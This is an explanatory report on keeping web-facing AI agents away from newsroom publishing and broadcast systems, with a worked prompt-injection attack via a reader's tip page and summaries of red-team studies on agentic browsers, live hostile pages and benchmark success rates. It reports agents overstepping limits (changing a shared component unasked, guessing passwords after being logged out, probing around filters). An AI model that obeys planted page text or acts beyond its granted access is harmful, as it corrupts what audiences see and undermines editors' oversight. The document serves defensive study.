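# Keeping web-facing AI agents separate from content management and broadcast systems

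## Web-facing agents and the systems that publish and broadcast

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, using software tools, to complete a task. News organisations use web-facing agents, which read pages and other material from the open internet, to watch rival outlets, collect documents and prepare drafts. The same organisations run systems that deliver content directly to the public, such as the software behind the website, the software that holds the evening bulletin's running order and the machines that put pictures on air. Keeping the agents separate from these systems is a computer security problem because anyone can write a web page that an agent might read. If that agent also has permission to change a publishing system, a stranger's words may change what the audience sees.

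### How an agent works, and where it runs

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. If an editor asks an agent to find the latest river levels on an environment agency's site, the program sends the model that request and a list of tools (open a page, click, type, save a file). The model returns one action, such as opening the agency's home page. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result as text or a picture of the screen. The model then receives the history so far plus the new result, and returns the next action. The loop continues until the model produces an answer instead of an action, or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

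The model receives the editor's request and the contents of the page in the same stream of input. This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. The surrounding software, rather than the model, does the clicking and saving with whatever accounts it holds, so the damage an agent can do depends heavily on where it runs and which logins it has there.

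A browser agent may run in a person's own session, as an extension or as part of the browser, and use the tabs, cookies and logins already there. If an editor has logged in to the website's publishing software, the agent can usually reach that software too, even though nobody decided to give it access. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power an agent has only because it runs in a logged-in session.

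A hosted agent has its own browser on a supplier's or employer's server. That browser normally starts with no logins, so the agent can reach an internal system only after somebody signs in through the browser or connects an account. This is a much safer starting point, but it lasts only until somebody adds access for convenience.

Scheduled automations run at set times, or whenever a new item arrives in a feed, with nobody watching. Ľachová (2026), in *Umelá inteligencia už ovplyvňuje prácu mnohých redakcií*, an article in the Slovak business daily Hospodárske noviny, describes AI systems at several publishers that now do the morning check of news agencies, competitors, social media and planned events, which staff used to do by hand. Such an automation can be harmless if it only emails a digest, but one that also files stories needs a stored password or key that works at any hour, and its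 owners may forget the key exists.

### The systems a story passes through

Write access is the ability to create, change, delete, publish or trigger something in a system. It covers very unequal powers, from saving a draft that three colleagues can see to sending a message to a million phones. The following example traces a story about a flooded town through a broadcaster that also runs a news site.

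Staff write, edit and publish web articles in a content management system (CMS). A new draft is invisible to the public and can be deleted without consequence. A publish command puts the article on the site, and often into feeds, apps and partner sites that copy it automatically. Most CMSs keep earlier versions, so an editor can restore a page in seconds, but the wrong version remains in search engines, aggregators and readers' screenshots. Quiet edits to old articles are probably the worst case, because a changed figure may go unnoticed for months, whereas a false headline on the front page draws complaints within minutes.

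For the evening programme, a producer adds the flood story to the newsroom computer system, which holds the scripts and the running order (rundown). A write to this system can reorder the programme, drop an item or change the words the presenter reads from the prompter. Such a change is easy to reverse at three in the afternoon, but two minutes before a six o'clock programme there may be no time to notice it. Once the presenter has read the altered sentence, the only remedy is a correction on air.

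Pictures of the flood go into the media archive with labels for place, date and usage rights. If someone relabels footage of one flood as another, or removes the note that a clip is not for reuse, the error may do no harm until a producer next searches for the clip, which could be much later. Staff can restore a label if the archive logs old values, but they can recover overwritten or purged footage only if a separate backup exists.

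The graphics system fills templates with text and numbers to produce graphics such as the name under a speaker's face, the map of closed roads, and the ticker along the bottom of the screen. Many templates draw their numbers from a data source, so writing to that source can change the screen without anyone opening the graphics software. An operator can quickly replace a wrong caption, but viewers will already have read it.

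Playout automation sends scheduled video, audio and graphics to air. A write to it can insert, remove or start an item on a live channel. Staff can then cut away, apologise and repair the schedule for the next hour, but they cannot take back what has already aired.

A push alert may go out at any point in the story's life, and often goes out first. It appears on locked phones and is often the only sentence the recipient reads about the flood that day. Some apps can replace or clear an alert that is still on the screen, but the usual correction is a second alert, which draws attention to the mistake and may reach people who missed the first.

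Listing who has write access to each system is therefore not enough, because the systems send data to one another. A CMS may send an alert when someone marks a story as breaking. Newsroom computer systems commonly pass the rundown to graphics and playout. An agent with write access to only one system may have some influence over several, and the people who granted the access may not know it.

### Two false reports from before modern agents

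Software that turns outside information into news is older than today's agents. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the Los Angeles Times, built Quakebot to draft stories from US Geological Survey earthquake alerts. According to Slate (2014), the program took the figures from any alert for an earthquake above a set size, put them into a prewritten template and left the story in the content management system for an editor to review and publish. After a magnitude 4.7 earthquake in March 2014, Schwencke glanced over the story and published it within about three minutes.

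On 21 June 2017 the USGS sent an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake ten miles west of Santa Barbara, and the Times published a Quakebot story about it. The earthquake had not happened. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the location of a 29 June 1925 earthquake, which the records had put about six miles off, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). The year changed from 1925 to 2025 in the email system, and the server treated the old record as a new event. The Times deleted its tweet and corrected the story, adding five updates by the following day.

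An automated check could have caught this false alert. Dalton (2017) pointed out in *Fake quake*, a report for the Associated Press, that the alert was dated eight years in the future. The earthquake never appeared on the USGS website, and nobody in a region of millions posted about feeling it. The emails warned that no seismologist had reviewed them. Quakebot used only one source, so none of this could count against the alert.

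The evidence conflicts on whether a person approved the story. A Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics, a site that reports on press errors, that "an editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published", but in its own tweet that evening the paper referred to deleting "an automated tweet". An editor may have looked at the story and let it through, perhaps in a hurry and trusting a bot that had been right hundreds of times, or the tweet may have gone out by a route that bypassed the editor. A newsroom designing an agent today should address the first risk by giving the editor better information and the second by closing that route.

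The USGS told iMediaEthics that it had added a human check before such alerts could go out, but false alerts still reached newspapers. SFist (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Sacramento Bee's website carried several false earthquake stories within a few days, at least one of them about a magnitude 3.7 earthquake off Santa Cruz County that never happened. The stories again came from false USGS alerts, which the agency quickly withdrew, and they bore the name of the parent company's earthquake bot. The site also published a false wildfire report. Nobody had attacked either newspaper. Their systems published false earthquake alerts that the USGS had sent by mistake.

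The Polish case was an attack in which the Polish Press Agency (PAP), the state news agency, appeared to report on 31 May 2024 that Poland would call up 200,000 citizens on 1 July and send them to Ukraine. The text went out at 2.00 p.m. and again at 2.20 p.m., according to Notes from Poland (2024), and the prime minister's chief of staff publicly denied it fifteen minutes after the first release. PAP's management said that its staff had neither written nor sent the dispatches, and that the agency had found and blocked the path someone had used to insert them.

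The next day, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told PAP (2024) that malware had captured passwords from one employee's accounts and that the attackers later used this access to publish. He said they had planned the operation over a longer period. Gawkowski and other Polish officials blamed Russia; the Russian embassy in Warsaw told Reuters it knew nothing of the incident, according to The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency*. The minister spoke before the security services had finished their report, so the details of the method are tentative, but nothing in the agency's own statement contradicts them.

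According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*, PAP removed the first dispatch after eight minutes. If that is right, the second appeared about twelve minutes later, after the government had already called the story false. Removing the first dispatch had left the attackers' write access intact. A news agency's customers are also other newsrooms, which may have copied a dispatch before it is withdrawn. PAP's managers thanked subscribers for helping to stop the dispatch, which suggests how much the recovery depended on people outside the agency.

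According to the minister, the attackers needed one employee's logins and did not have to hack the publishing system itself. A browser agent working in an editor's logged-in session already has that kind of access, so anyone who can steer the agent may not need to steal a password.

### How far agents had entered newsrooms by late 2026

Some news outlets now build their editorial process around AI from the start and let agents do most of the work between source and reader. Kahn (2026) interviewed people behind five of these outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, an article first published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in October. Jindex.ai, a database created by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, had recorded about 30 such outlets worldwide.

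Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, publishes articles without human approval. Each morning two agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently. Automated checks filter what they find, and the system then picks and writes stories under a published charter. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and can block an article. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and accepts responsibility for the results, but does not select or review stories. The charter bans crime and court reporting and restricts health coverage, which limits the harm a bad article can do. It is less clear whether the verifiers would stop a planted story, since two agents that read the same false page can agree with each other.

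RuntimeWire, an American technology site founded in May 2026, involves its founder more closely. In August, Ryan Merket spotted a disclosure about misbehaving OpenAI agents in the transcript of a conference talk, judged it newsworthy and fed it to the system. The first version went live about six minutes later, three hours ahead of Wired. Not every story gets that attention, since Merket told Kahn that part of the job is deciding what the system may publish automatically. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes software that reads technology news while its owner sleeps, then writes stories and sends material to YouTube, X, a podcast feed and an email list. A mistake would need correcting in each of those places. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* (December 2026) covers a company building a business around this model by letting one-person newsrooms automate writing,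 publishing and marketing.

Thirty outlets is a small number, and it measures the wrong thing for most editors because it excludes every conventional newsroom where a reporter has a browser agent open beside the CMS. There are probably far more of these newsrooms, and they are harder to count, because reporters can start using agents without any decision by management.

The American station group E.W. Scripps told investors that it would turn its local stations into an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company", Aspen Digital reported. Its president of media, Dean Littleton, explained the reasons in *Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom* (Butts, 2026). Core revenue across about 60 stations has fallen by 30 to 50 per cent in twenty years. The company will put breaking news on streams first instead of holding it for scheduled bulletins, starting in a dozen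 smaller markets. It announced the change together with the loss of 268 news jobs. A strategy for investors is weak evidence about which software has which permissions, but it does show the pressure on newsrooms. Producing news faster with fewer staff leaves less time to check a change before it reaches the public.

### Which connections should exist

These cases offer less support than one might expect for the usual argument that a direct path from the web to the audience saves time. In 2014 Quakebot needed about three minutes with an editor in the path, while RuntimeWire's conference story took six. The jobs differ, since filling in a template is much less work than checking a disclosure against other records, but a person's click was plainly not the main source of delay in the earthquake story.

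Most tasks that involve reading the web don't require the power to publish, alter the archive or start a clip on air. An agent that looks up river levels only has to return a number and a link, one that watches competitors only has to message the news desk, and one that drafts articles only needs somewhere to save a draft. There is a stronger case for giving an earthquake bot a fast route to publication, but the newsroom could still restrict that route to one kind of story from one source, with a check on the date.

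Before choosing filters or writing warnings for staff, a newsroom has to list every route by which material from the open web can reach the audience, including indirect routes through feeds, logged-in browsers and systems that trigger one another. It then has to ask what job needs each route and whether the route should exist.

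## How a web page can steer an agent into changing an internal system

When a newsroom lists the ways an agent could reach its CMS, the one it is most likely to miss is a browser where somebody has already logged in. If an agent reads a web page while it can use that login, an attacker may need only the right words on the page to change something in the CMS.

### Instructions, data and borrowed rights

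Most software keeps its instructions apart from the material it works on. If an editor types "delete this article" into the body of a story, the CMS saves the words as text, because deleting an article requires a separate command. A language model has no such division, since requests and web pages reach it in the same stream of input. Training makes models far more likely to follow the editor's instructions than those on a web page, but this is a learned tendency that no part of the program enforces.

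Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. Planted text can make a chatbot give a wrong answer, but Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can use any action available to the agent, such as filling in forms or downloading files.

This kind of failure long predates language models. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own rights on their behalf. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no right to access those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The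 permission checks passed because the compiler was allowed to write there.

Ambient authority turns a browser agent into a deputy of this kind. When a producer logs in to the CMS, it gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to that site. If the cookie matches a valid session, the CMS carries out the request. It cannot distinguish a request made by the producer from one made by an agent doing the producer's work or by an agent that a stranger's page has steered.

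Cross-site request forgery is an older, simpler version of this problem. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookie. Many sites now defend against this by putting a secret value in each form, which a page from another site cannot read. This doesn't help against a misled agent, because the agent opens the real form as the producer would and submits it with the secret value included.

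Planted text can also be in an internal record. Reco, a security vendor, put a false routing note inside a customer record that a sales agent running on Claude Fable 5 was due to read. The agent had standing instructions to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them, but it followed the note and looked up another company's deals, which were unrelated to its task. One case from a company that sells protection is weak evidence of how often this happens. But newsroom systems also contain a lot of text from outsiders, such as reader tips, comments and contributed captions, so an agent that never opens a browser could still encounter an injection.

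### From a reader's tip to an altered article

Suppose a producer asks a browser agent to summarise a page about the flooded town that a reader has sent in. The producer is logged in to the CMS in another tab. An attack could go as follows, and each kind of safeguard could stop it at a different point.

1. The supposed reader publishes a plausible account of a flooded street, adds text meant for AI agents, and sends the link through the tip form. The extra text may sit where a human visitor won't see it. The newsroom has no control over this step.
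2. The producer opens the link and asks for a summary. Staff rules could stop the attack here if they led the producer to use a separate browser with no CMS login. The agent might still read the planted text, but it would have no session to misuse.
3. The browser sends the page's text to the model along with the producer's request. A filter could catch the planted text at this point, if it resembles the attacks on which the filter's makers trained it.
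4. The model returns an action that opens the CMS, when it should have returned a summary. A more resistant model would ignore the planted text. A design that divides the work would also help, since a model with no tools can only return words.
5. The browser performs the action and attaches the producer's cookie. Software that checks each action could refuse, because summarising one page gives no reason to visit the CMS. A network rule could also block the connection, if the agent's browser runs somewhere that the rule covers.
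6. The agent opens yesterday's flood story and changes the number of dead. An account of its own, with the right to read articles or save drafts, would stop it from altering a published one. Here it has the producer's account and all of the producer's rights.
7. The agent presses the update button, and the CMS sends the new version to the site, the app and partner feeds. An approval gate would hold the change in a staging area until a second person accepted it. The gate needs to be in the CMS, because a confirmation box in the producer's own session is one more button that the agent can press.
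8. The agent returns an ordinary summary of the tip. From here only logs and stored versions can help, and the log shows the producer's name.

If the producer had instead been logged in to the newsroom computer system through the browser, the false number might have gone to the presenter's prompter.

The attack works only if all of these steps succeed, which is harder than it may look. The agent may stop halfway, fail to find the article or ask the producer a question, and a producer who is watching the screen may see the agent open the CMS. But the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and can keep trying because a newsroom invites strangers to send it links.

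### The three-part condition

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent can leak secrets when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker plants instructions in the content that get the agent to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. The agent in the example has all three, since the CMS holds unpublished stories and perhaps notes on sources, the tip page is untrusted, and the browser can open any address.

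The rule is a good test for the risk of data theft, but it is too lenient for a newsroom worried about false stories. An attacker can change a published death toll through an agent that only reads untrusted content and has write access. The agent doesn't have to send anything back, because the attacker can check the result on the public site. Blocking the agent from contacting unknown addresses makes a leak much harder but doesn't prevent the false edit. Publishing is also a form of outside communication, since an agent could paste confidential notes into a live story.

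### What researchers did to real browsers

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2026, reports tests on several browsers with built-in agents. It doesn't name the products because their makers declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement for fixing a flaw before publication.

The testers sorted the places where data can sit into four zones: the agent's conversation, the supplier's servers, the individual websites a person uses, and the rest of the internet. They looked for ways to move data between zones that should stay apart. The simplest attack only moved text into the conversation. They used a shared text file and a PDF to get an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The text file also made the agent show a harmless description when the user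 asked for a summary, so the ordinary summary in the last step of the tip-page example is realistic.

Other attacks involved online accounts. In one, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent silently logged them in to an account the attacker controlled, where they might then type something private. In another, the agent fetched data from a site where the user was logged in and passed it to the attacker. A direct message on Instagram could make an agent reveal contact names or snippets of other messages when the user asked for a summary of the page. The agents' guardrails did little to prevent these attacks. When a browser allowed only approved addresses, the testers hid the stolen data in a request for a non-existent part of Wikipedia's site and read it from the network traffic.

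Trail of Bits blames missing isolation for these results more than any single bug. Browsers have long followed the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading what another site shows the user. That policy does not restrict an agent in the same way, so the agent can read one site and then act on another. The browsers in the study also automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests, much as in cross-site request forgery. Better filtering would still leave this path open to any attack the filter misses. The explanation is persuasive because the same few paths account for attacks that look very different.

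The study shows that such attacks are possible but gives no success rates. None of its attacks edited a document in a work system, so it doesn't directly show that an agent could be made to alter an article. That is a fairly small inference, though, because an agent that can log a user in to a different account is already changing things on the user's behalf.

A later test suggests that the problem wasn't confined to a few weak products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX tried one attack on six AI browsers and plugins, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. The attack used a page set up as a game in which wrong answers won. All six agents then followed a link into the user's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, copied dummy login credentials from it and sent them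 off. OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and LayerX said that Anthropic's fix didn't work. An attack can also work without hostile text. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), another browser extension could forge the click that starts Claude's extension.

### Hostile pages on the live web

Attackers have also begun to use these methods on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them. They hid the text meant for agents off-screen or in the structured metadata that search engines and other programs read.

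One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and directed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 models, and four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The other site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate when shown it alone, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

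The attackers in both campaigns wanted small payments and traffic, not access to publishing systems, and they caught whichever agents came across their pages. Newsrooms are still exposed because agents that collect news search often, and often on subjects where the top results are only minutes old. Comparing a page with a genuine source helps when the planted text makes a false claim, but it would help less when the text tells the agent to do something else.

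### Whether better models will ignore such text

Of the 26 models, 22 didn't pay, and there is good evidence that newer models will do better. The Decoder suggested in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The same article noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

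The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. The benchmark uses attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked across many models, and it measures how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. The July figures below are from Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures are from the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

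| Model | Benchmark version | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | not given | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | not given | 43.9% |

Fable 5.1's attack success rates are very low, but most of the successful attacks came in tasks where the agent operates a graphical screen. In those tasks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent. An agent that edits an article through the CMS's web page works in much the same way. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

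Opus 5 did worse in September than in July, probably because the test had changed rather than the model. Gray Swan had added 670 new attacks and nine scenarios, and the test setup now passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do when a filter flags a request as risky. OpenAI's own results also suggest that scores depend a good deal on the test. In August, its indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 per cent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna resisted those attacks better than Sol but did far worse on Gray Swan's benchmark.

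More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to these attacks. In the July browser test, with the extra safeguards off and ten attempts per scenario, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 29.7 per cent against its powerful Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against the smaller Sonnet 5. A newsroom that buys the strongest model could therefore get a more vulnerable one.

The zero for browsers is a result for the whole product, including software around the model that inspects incoming text and blocks risky actions. Without that software, 2.64 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded in the September test, again with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic had developed the September attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer defences. The sample is also small. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try,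 a result of zero would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Attackers who can adapt to a defence succeed much more often. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic's cards cite, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of them, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The original tests had mainly shown that the defences could stop attacks their designers already knew about.

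Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, has since produced a similar result on a current model. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. In July, 0.56 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. In September, when an older stand-in model answered more than half of the requests, the rate was 2.68 per cent. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, and at least once on every task.

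These results may overstate the risk to a newsroom. The stronger Shade trained on the same 40 tasks it was tested on, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive assumption. An outsider doesn't know how a newsroom has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may draw attention. All of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test also came through the older stand-in, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive and may be a sign of real progress, but users get the combination of the two, against which 56.87 per cent of attempts succeeded. It seems reasonable to choose a resistant model and expect far fewer accidents from it, but not to rely on its judgement alone to stop a tip page from changing the front page.

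### How a low rate adds up

If a hostile page succeeds with probability *p* each time an agent reads one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one page in a thousand carried an attack relevant to a newsroom's agents, agents that open 2,000 pages a day would meet two attacks a day, or 730 a year. That share is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. At Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 52 per cent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1 per cent, the chance passes one half after about 22 encounters, or eleven days. If only one page in 100,000 is hostile, the yearly chance falls to about 0.7 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk therefore depends as much on the share of hostile pages, which a newsroom cannot control,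 as on its choice of model.

Repeated attacks on an agent are not fully independent. Some attacks work well against a given model and others hardly ever do, so an attack that fails once is likely to fail again. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical system succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100 per cent by the 200th. When success rates vary between attacks like this, a formula that assumes independence overstates the risk from a given average rate.

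But the same clustering means that a page that works once will probably work again on every desk that opens it with the same agent. The average rate also comes from tests with known attacks. An attacker who can test pages on a copy of the product may find one that succeeds much more often than average, and it could work the first time an agent opens it.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also make a harmful change when none of the pages it reads is malicious. Anthropic used software to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes of Opus 5 and found that the model frequently did more than the user had asked, especially on coding tasks. In one session, a user wanted only an explanation of how a feature worked. The model noticed an error in its earlier work, considered asking whether to fix it, and then changed a shared component without asking. It told the user afterwards and offered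 to undo the change. That may be tolerable in a code project, but if an agent changed a live article this way, readers would see the change before the editor could accept the offer to undo it.

Blocked agents sometimes look for another way in. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, tried common passwords and eventually found another way to get in that someone had left open. Anthropic traced a related problem in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to training exercises that had mistakenly rewarded guessing credentials. The behaviour then spread to exercises the model had not trained on. The company says it removed the faulty exercises from future training.

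Such incidents are rare. Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. But an agent that takes twenty steps per task produces ten thousand responses in 500 tasks, so a busy newsroom could run enough tasks to see one. The rate in a newsroom could be higher or lower, because Anthropic's staff use the model for very different work.

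In a newsroom, a well-meant but wrong edit is a more likely accident than password guessing. Suppose an editor asks an agent to summarise the flood coverage, and the agent finds 12 deaths reported in Monday's story and 19 in Wednesday's. Both figures were correct when published. If the agent has write access and "corrects" Monday's story, it falsifies the record while trying to help. A filter for hostile text would not prevent this, because neither story contains any, but a read-only account would.

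## Permissions: separate agent accounts and separate rights to read, draft and publish

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the rights its task needs. Newsrooms have long applied this rule to people, so that a trainee can write a story but can't put it on the front page. It suits agents even better, because a permission check doesn't depend on how a model reads a web page. When a command reaches the CMS, ordinary code looks up the account that sent it, checks that account's rights, and either carries out the command or returns an error. If the account has no right to publish, an attempt to publish fails whether the agent misunderstood the editor, followed instructions planted in a web page or tried to be helpful.

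### Why an agent needs its own account

The quickest way to connect an agent to a CMS is to give it a journalist's login. But a political editor's account may also let the agent publish, rewrite the archive and send alerts, when it only needs to save drafts.

With a shared login, an investigator looking into the tip-page attack would also have to work out from timings and memory which changes were the producer's. If the agent has its own account, the investigator can list every change the agent made after opening the tip page.

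When an agent goes wrong shortly before a bulletin, someone has to cut off its access at once, or the damage may be repeated, as it was at the Polish Press Agency. Giving the agent its own account lets staff disable it without locking anyone else out. If it shares the producer's login, people will hesitate to disable that login because the producer would be locked out just before the bulletin.

An account can also have an end date. An agent for election night needs access for perhaps two days, but if it uses a journalist's login, it could keep that access for as long as the journalist stays, which may be ten years. Automation keys can have end dates too, so that forgotten keys stop working unless someone renews them.

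Ideally, each job has its own account, because six agents sharing one login called "AI" would bring back most of these problems. A small newsroom won't want to manage a dozen accounts, but two or three would probably give it most of the benefit.

An account limits an agent only if the agent has no other way into the system, such as a journalist's logged-in browser or a guessed password. The newsroom should therefore keep passwords for other accounts out of the agent's reach and investigate when the system repeatedly refuses the agent's requests.

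### How WordPress checks an agent's request

WordPress, the publishing software behind many news sites, now has its own permission system for agents. Version 6.9 introduced "abilities", each of which is one defined action, such as fetching a post. A developer registers an ability with a name, a description of its input and output, a function that performs the action, and a permission check, according to *From Abilities to AI Agents*, a February 2026 guide on the WordPress Developer Blog. The check normally tests whether the current user has a particular right, such as the right to edit posts.

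A separate package, the MCP Adapter, makes abilities available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Its default server offers only abilities that a developer has flagged as public. The flag controls whether an agent can find and call an ability, but the right to use it comes from the WordPress user account that the call runs under. Whoever sets up the connection names this account in a configuration file.

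Suppose a drafting agent wants to save a story about the flood, and a developer has registered an ability for saving drafts.

1. The AI program sends the request to the adapter with the username and password of the agent's account. WordPress can issue an "application password" for this, which is separate from the user's main one.
2. WordPress identifies the account. By default any logged-in user can reach the adapter, including a Subscriber, the lowest standard role, as a review by the hosting company InstaWP points out.
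3. The adapter confirms that the ability is public.
4. WordPress checks that the input has the right form, then runs the ability's permission check against the agent's account.
5. If the check passes, the function saves the draft. Otherwise the agent receives an error.

How much the permission checks protect a site depends heavily on which account the agent uses. The sample configurations in the February guide log in as an administrator, but its security advice, further down the page, is to create a dedicated user with limited rights, especially on a live site. An administrator passes nearly every permission check, so anyone who copies the samples gets almost no protection from the checks. The choice is understandable because the samples are mostly for developers trying the adapter on their own machines, but people do copy samples. The local examples in the later documentation, WordPress'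 *MCP Adapter*, still use the administrator account.

Those local examples also start the adapter from the command line with a username and no password, so an agent that can run commands on the same machine could restart it under a different username. A web connection with a limited account is safer.

The permission check may also be too weak. The adapter's documentation includes a sample ability that can return drafts and private posts but requires only the "read" right, which every logged-in user has. On a news site running that code, a Subscriber account could fetch an unfinished investigation. According to InstaWP, if a check crashes, the request is safely refused, but if a check wrongly passes, there is no log entry.

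WordPress 7.1 lets other plugins step in after the permission check, and WordPress (2026) warns developers that such a plugin can turn a refusal into permission. A plugin can also return a result before any of the checks run, which WordPress suggests for caching and approval workflows, among other uses. Editors therefore can't learn what an agent may do just by reading the abilities the newsroom has enabled.

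### Which abilities WordPress plans to add

In July 2026, WordPress developers proposed three standard abilities for reading a site's settings, content and users. WordPress' *Merge Proposal* (2026) leaves protection against prompt injection out of scope. The abilities return stored text unchanged, and the model has to treat it as data. This is defensible, since a CMS can't reliably tell a quotation from an attack, but it means the newsroom has to rely on the model and the account's permissions for protection.

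An agent needs a right called `manage_options` to look up the site's title through the settings ability. This right also lets a user change settings, and normally only administrators have it. A site owner who wants a harmless lookup may therefore give the agent an administrator account. The ability itself can't change anything, but the agent could use the account to make changes through any other route it finds.

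The same developers plan to add a content management ability later, with options to publish content and move it to the trash. WordPress' *Abilities API component* (2026), a list of open tickets, lists content management abilities for version 7.2. In an earlier test of a create-post ability, in WordPress's ticket tracker, the caller publishes the new post immediately by setting its status to "publish". If one tool both creates and publishes posts, a newsroom can't allow drafts but block publishing by switching tools on or off. It has to rely on the account's rights or on extra code that checks the status.

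### Plugins that start with everything on or off

Site owners who don't want to write code can install a plugin that supplies ready-made abilities. *Enable Abilities for MCP*, by fabiomontenegro1987, has 58, including ones that delete posts and replace text inside them. All are enabled when the owner first activates the plugin, although at least one added in a later update starts disabled. The plugin requires the right to publish even to create a draft, so an agent that uses it to write drafts needs an account that can also publish.

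*Agent Abilities for MCP* has 153 abilities, all disabled by default. It offers to create a low-privilege user for the agent, checks that user's rights again at each call, and logs both refusals and successes. The owner can also force every new post to be a draft, though this setting is off by default. A later version adds a read-only switch that stops WordPress from registering any ability that writes.

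Starting with everything off is the better default because mistakes are easier to notice. If an owner forgets to enable something, a reporter complains the same morning, but nobody complains about an unused power to delete posts. The account still matters more than the default. The simplest way to connect the all-off plugin is through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program without giving it their password, but the agent then acts through that person's own account. An administrator who connects it this way and ticks every box gets an agent about as powerful as the other plugin would allow. If the agent's account can't publish or delete, either plugin should refuse the most harmful requests.

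### What an access token should allow

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service instead of a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July, sets out how agents obtain tokens for tools they reach over the web. It makes authorisation optional, so a newsroom has to check whether each tool uses it. If a tool does, the agent's program first calls the tool's server without a token. The server rejects the request and lists the permissions required. The program then opens a browser page where a person can approve them, receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

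A token's scope is the list of things it permits. A server for newsroom drafts might define one scope for reading drafts and another for creating them, and the drafting agent's token would have only those two.

A token's audience is the service it is valid for. The agent's program has to name that service when it requests the token, and the service has to reject any token issued for another one. Otherwise, someone who steals a token for the picture archive could try it on the CMS.

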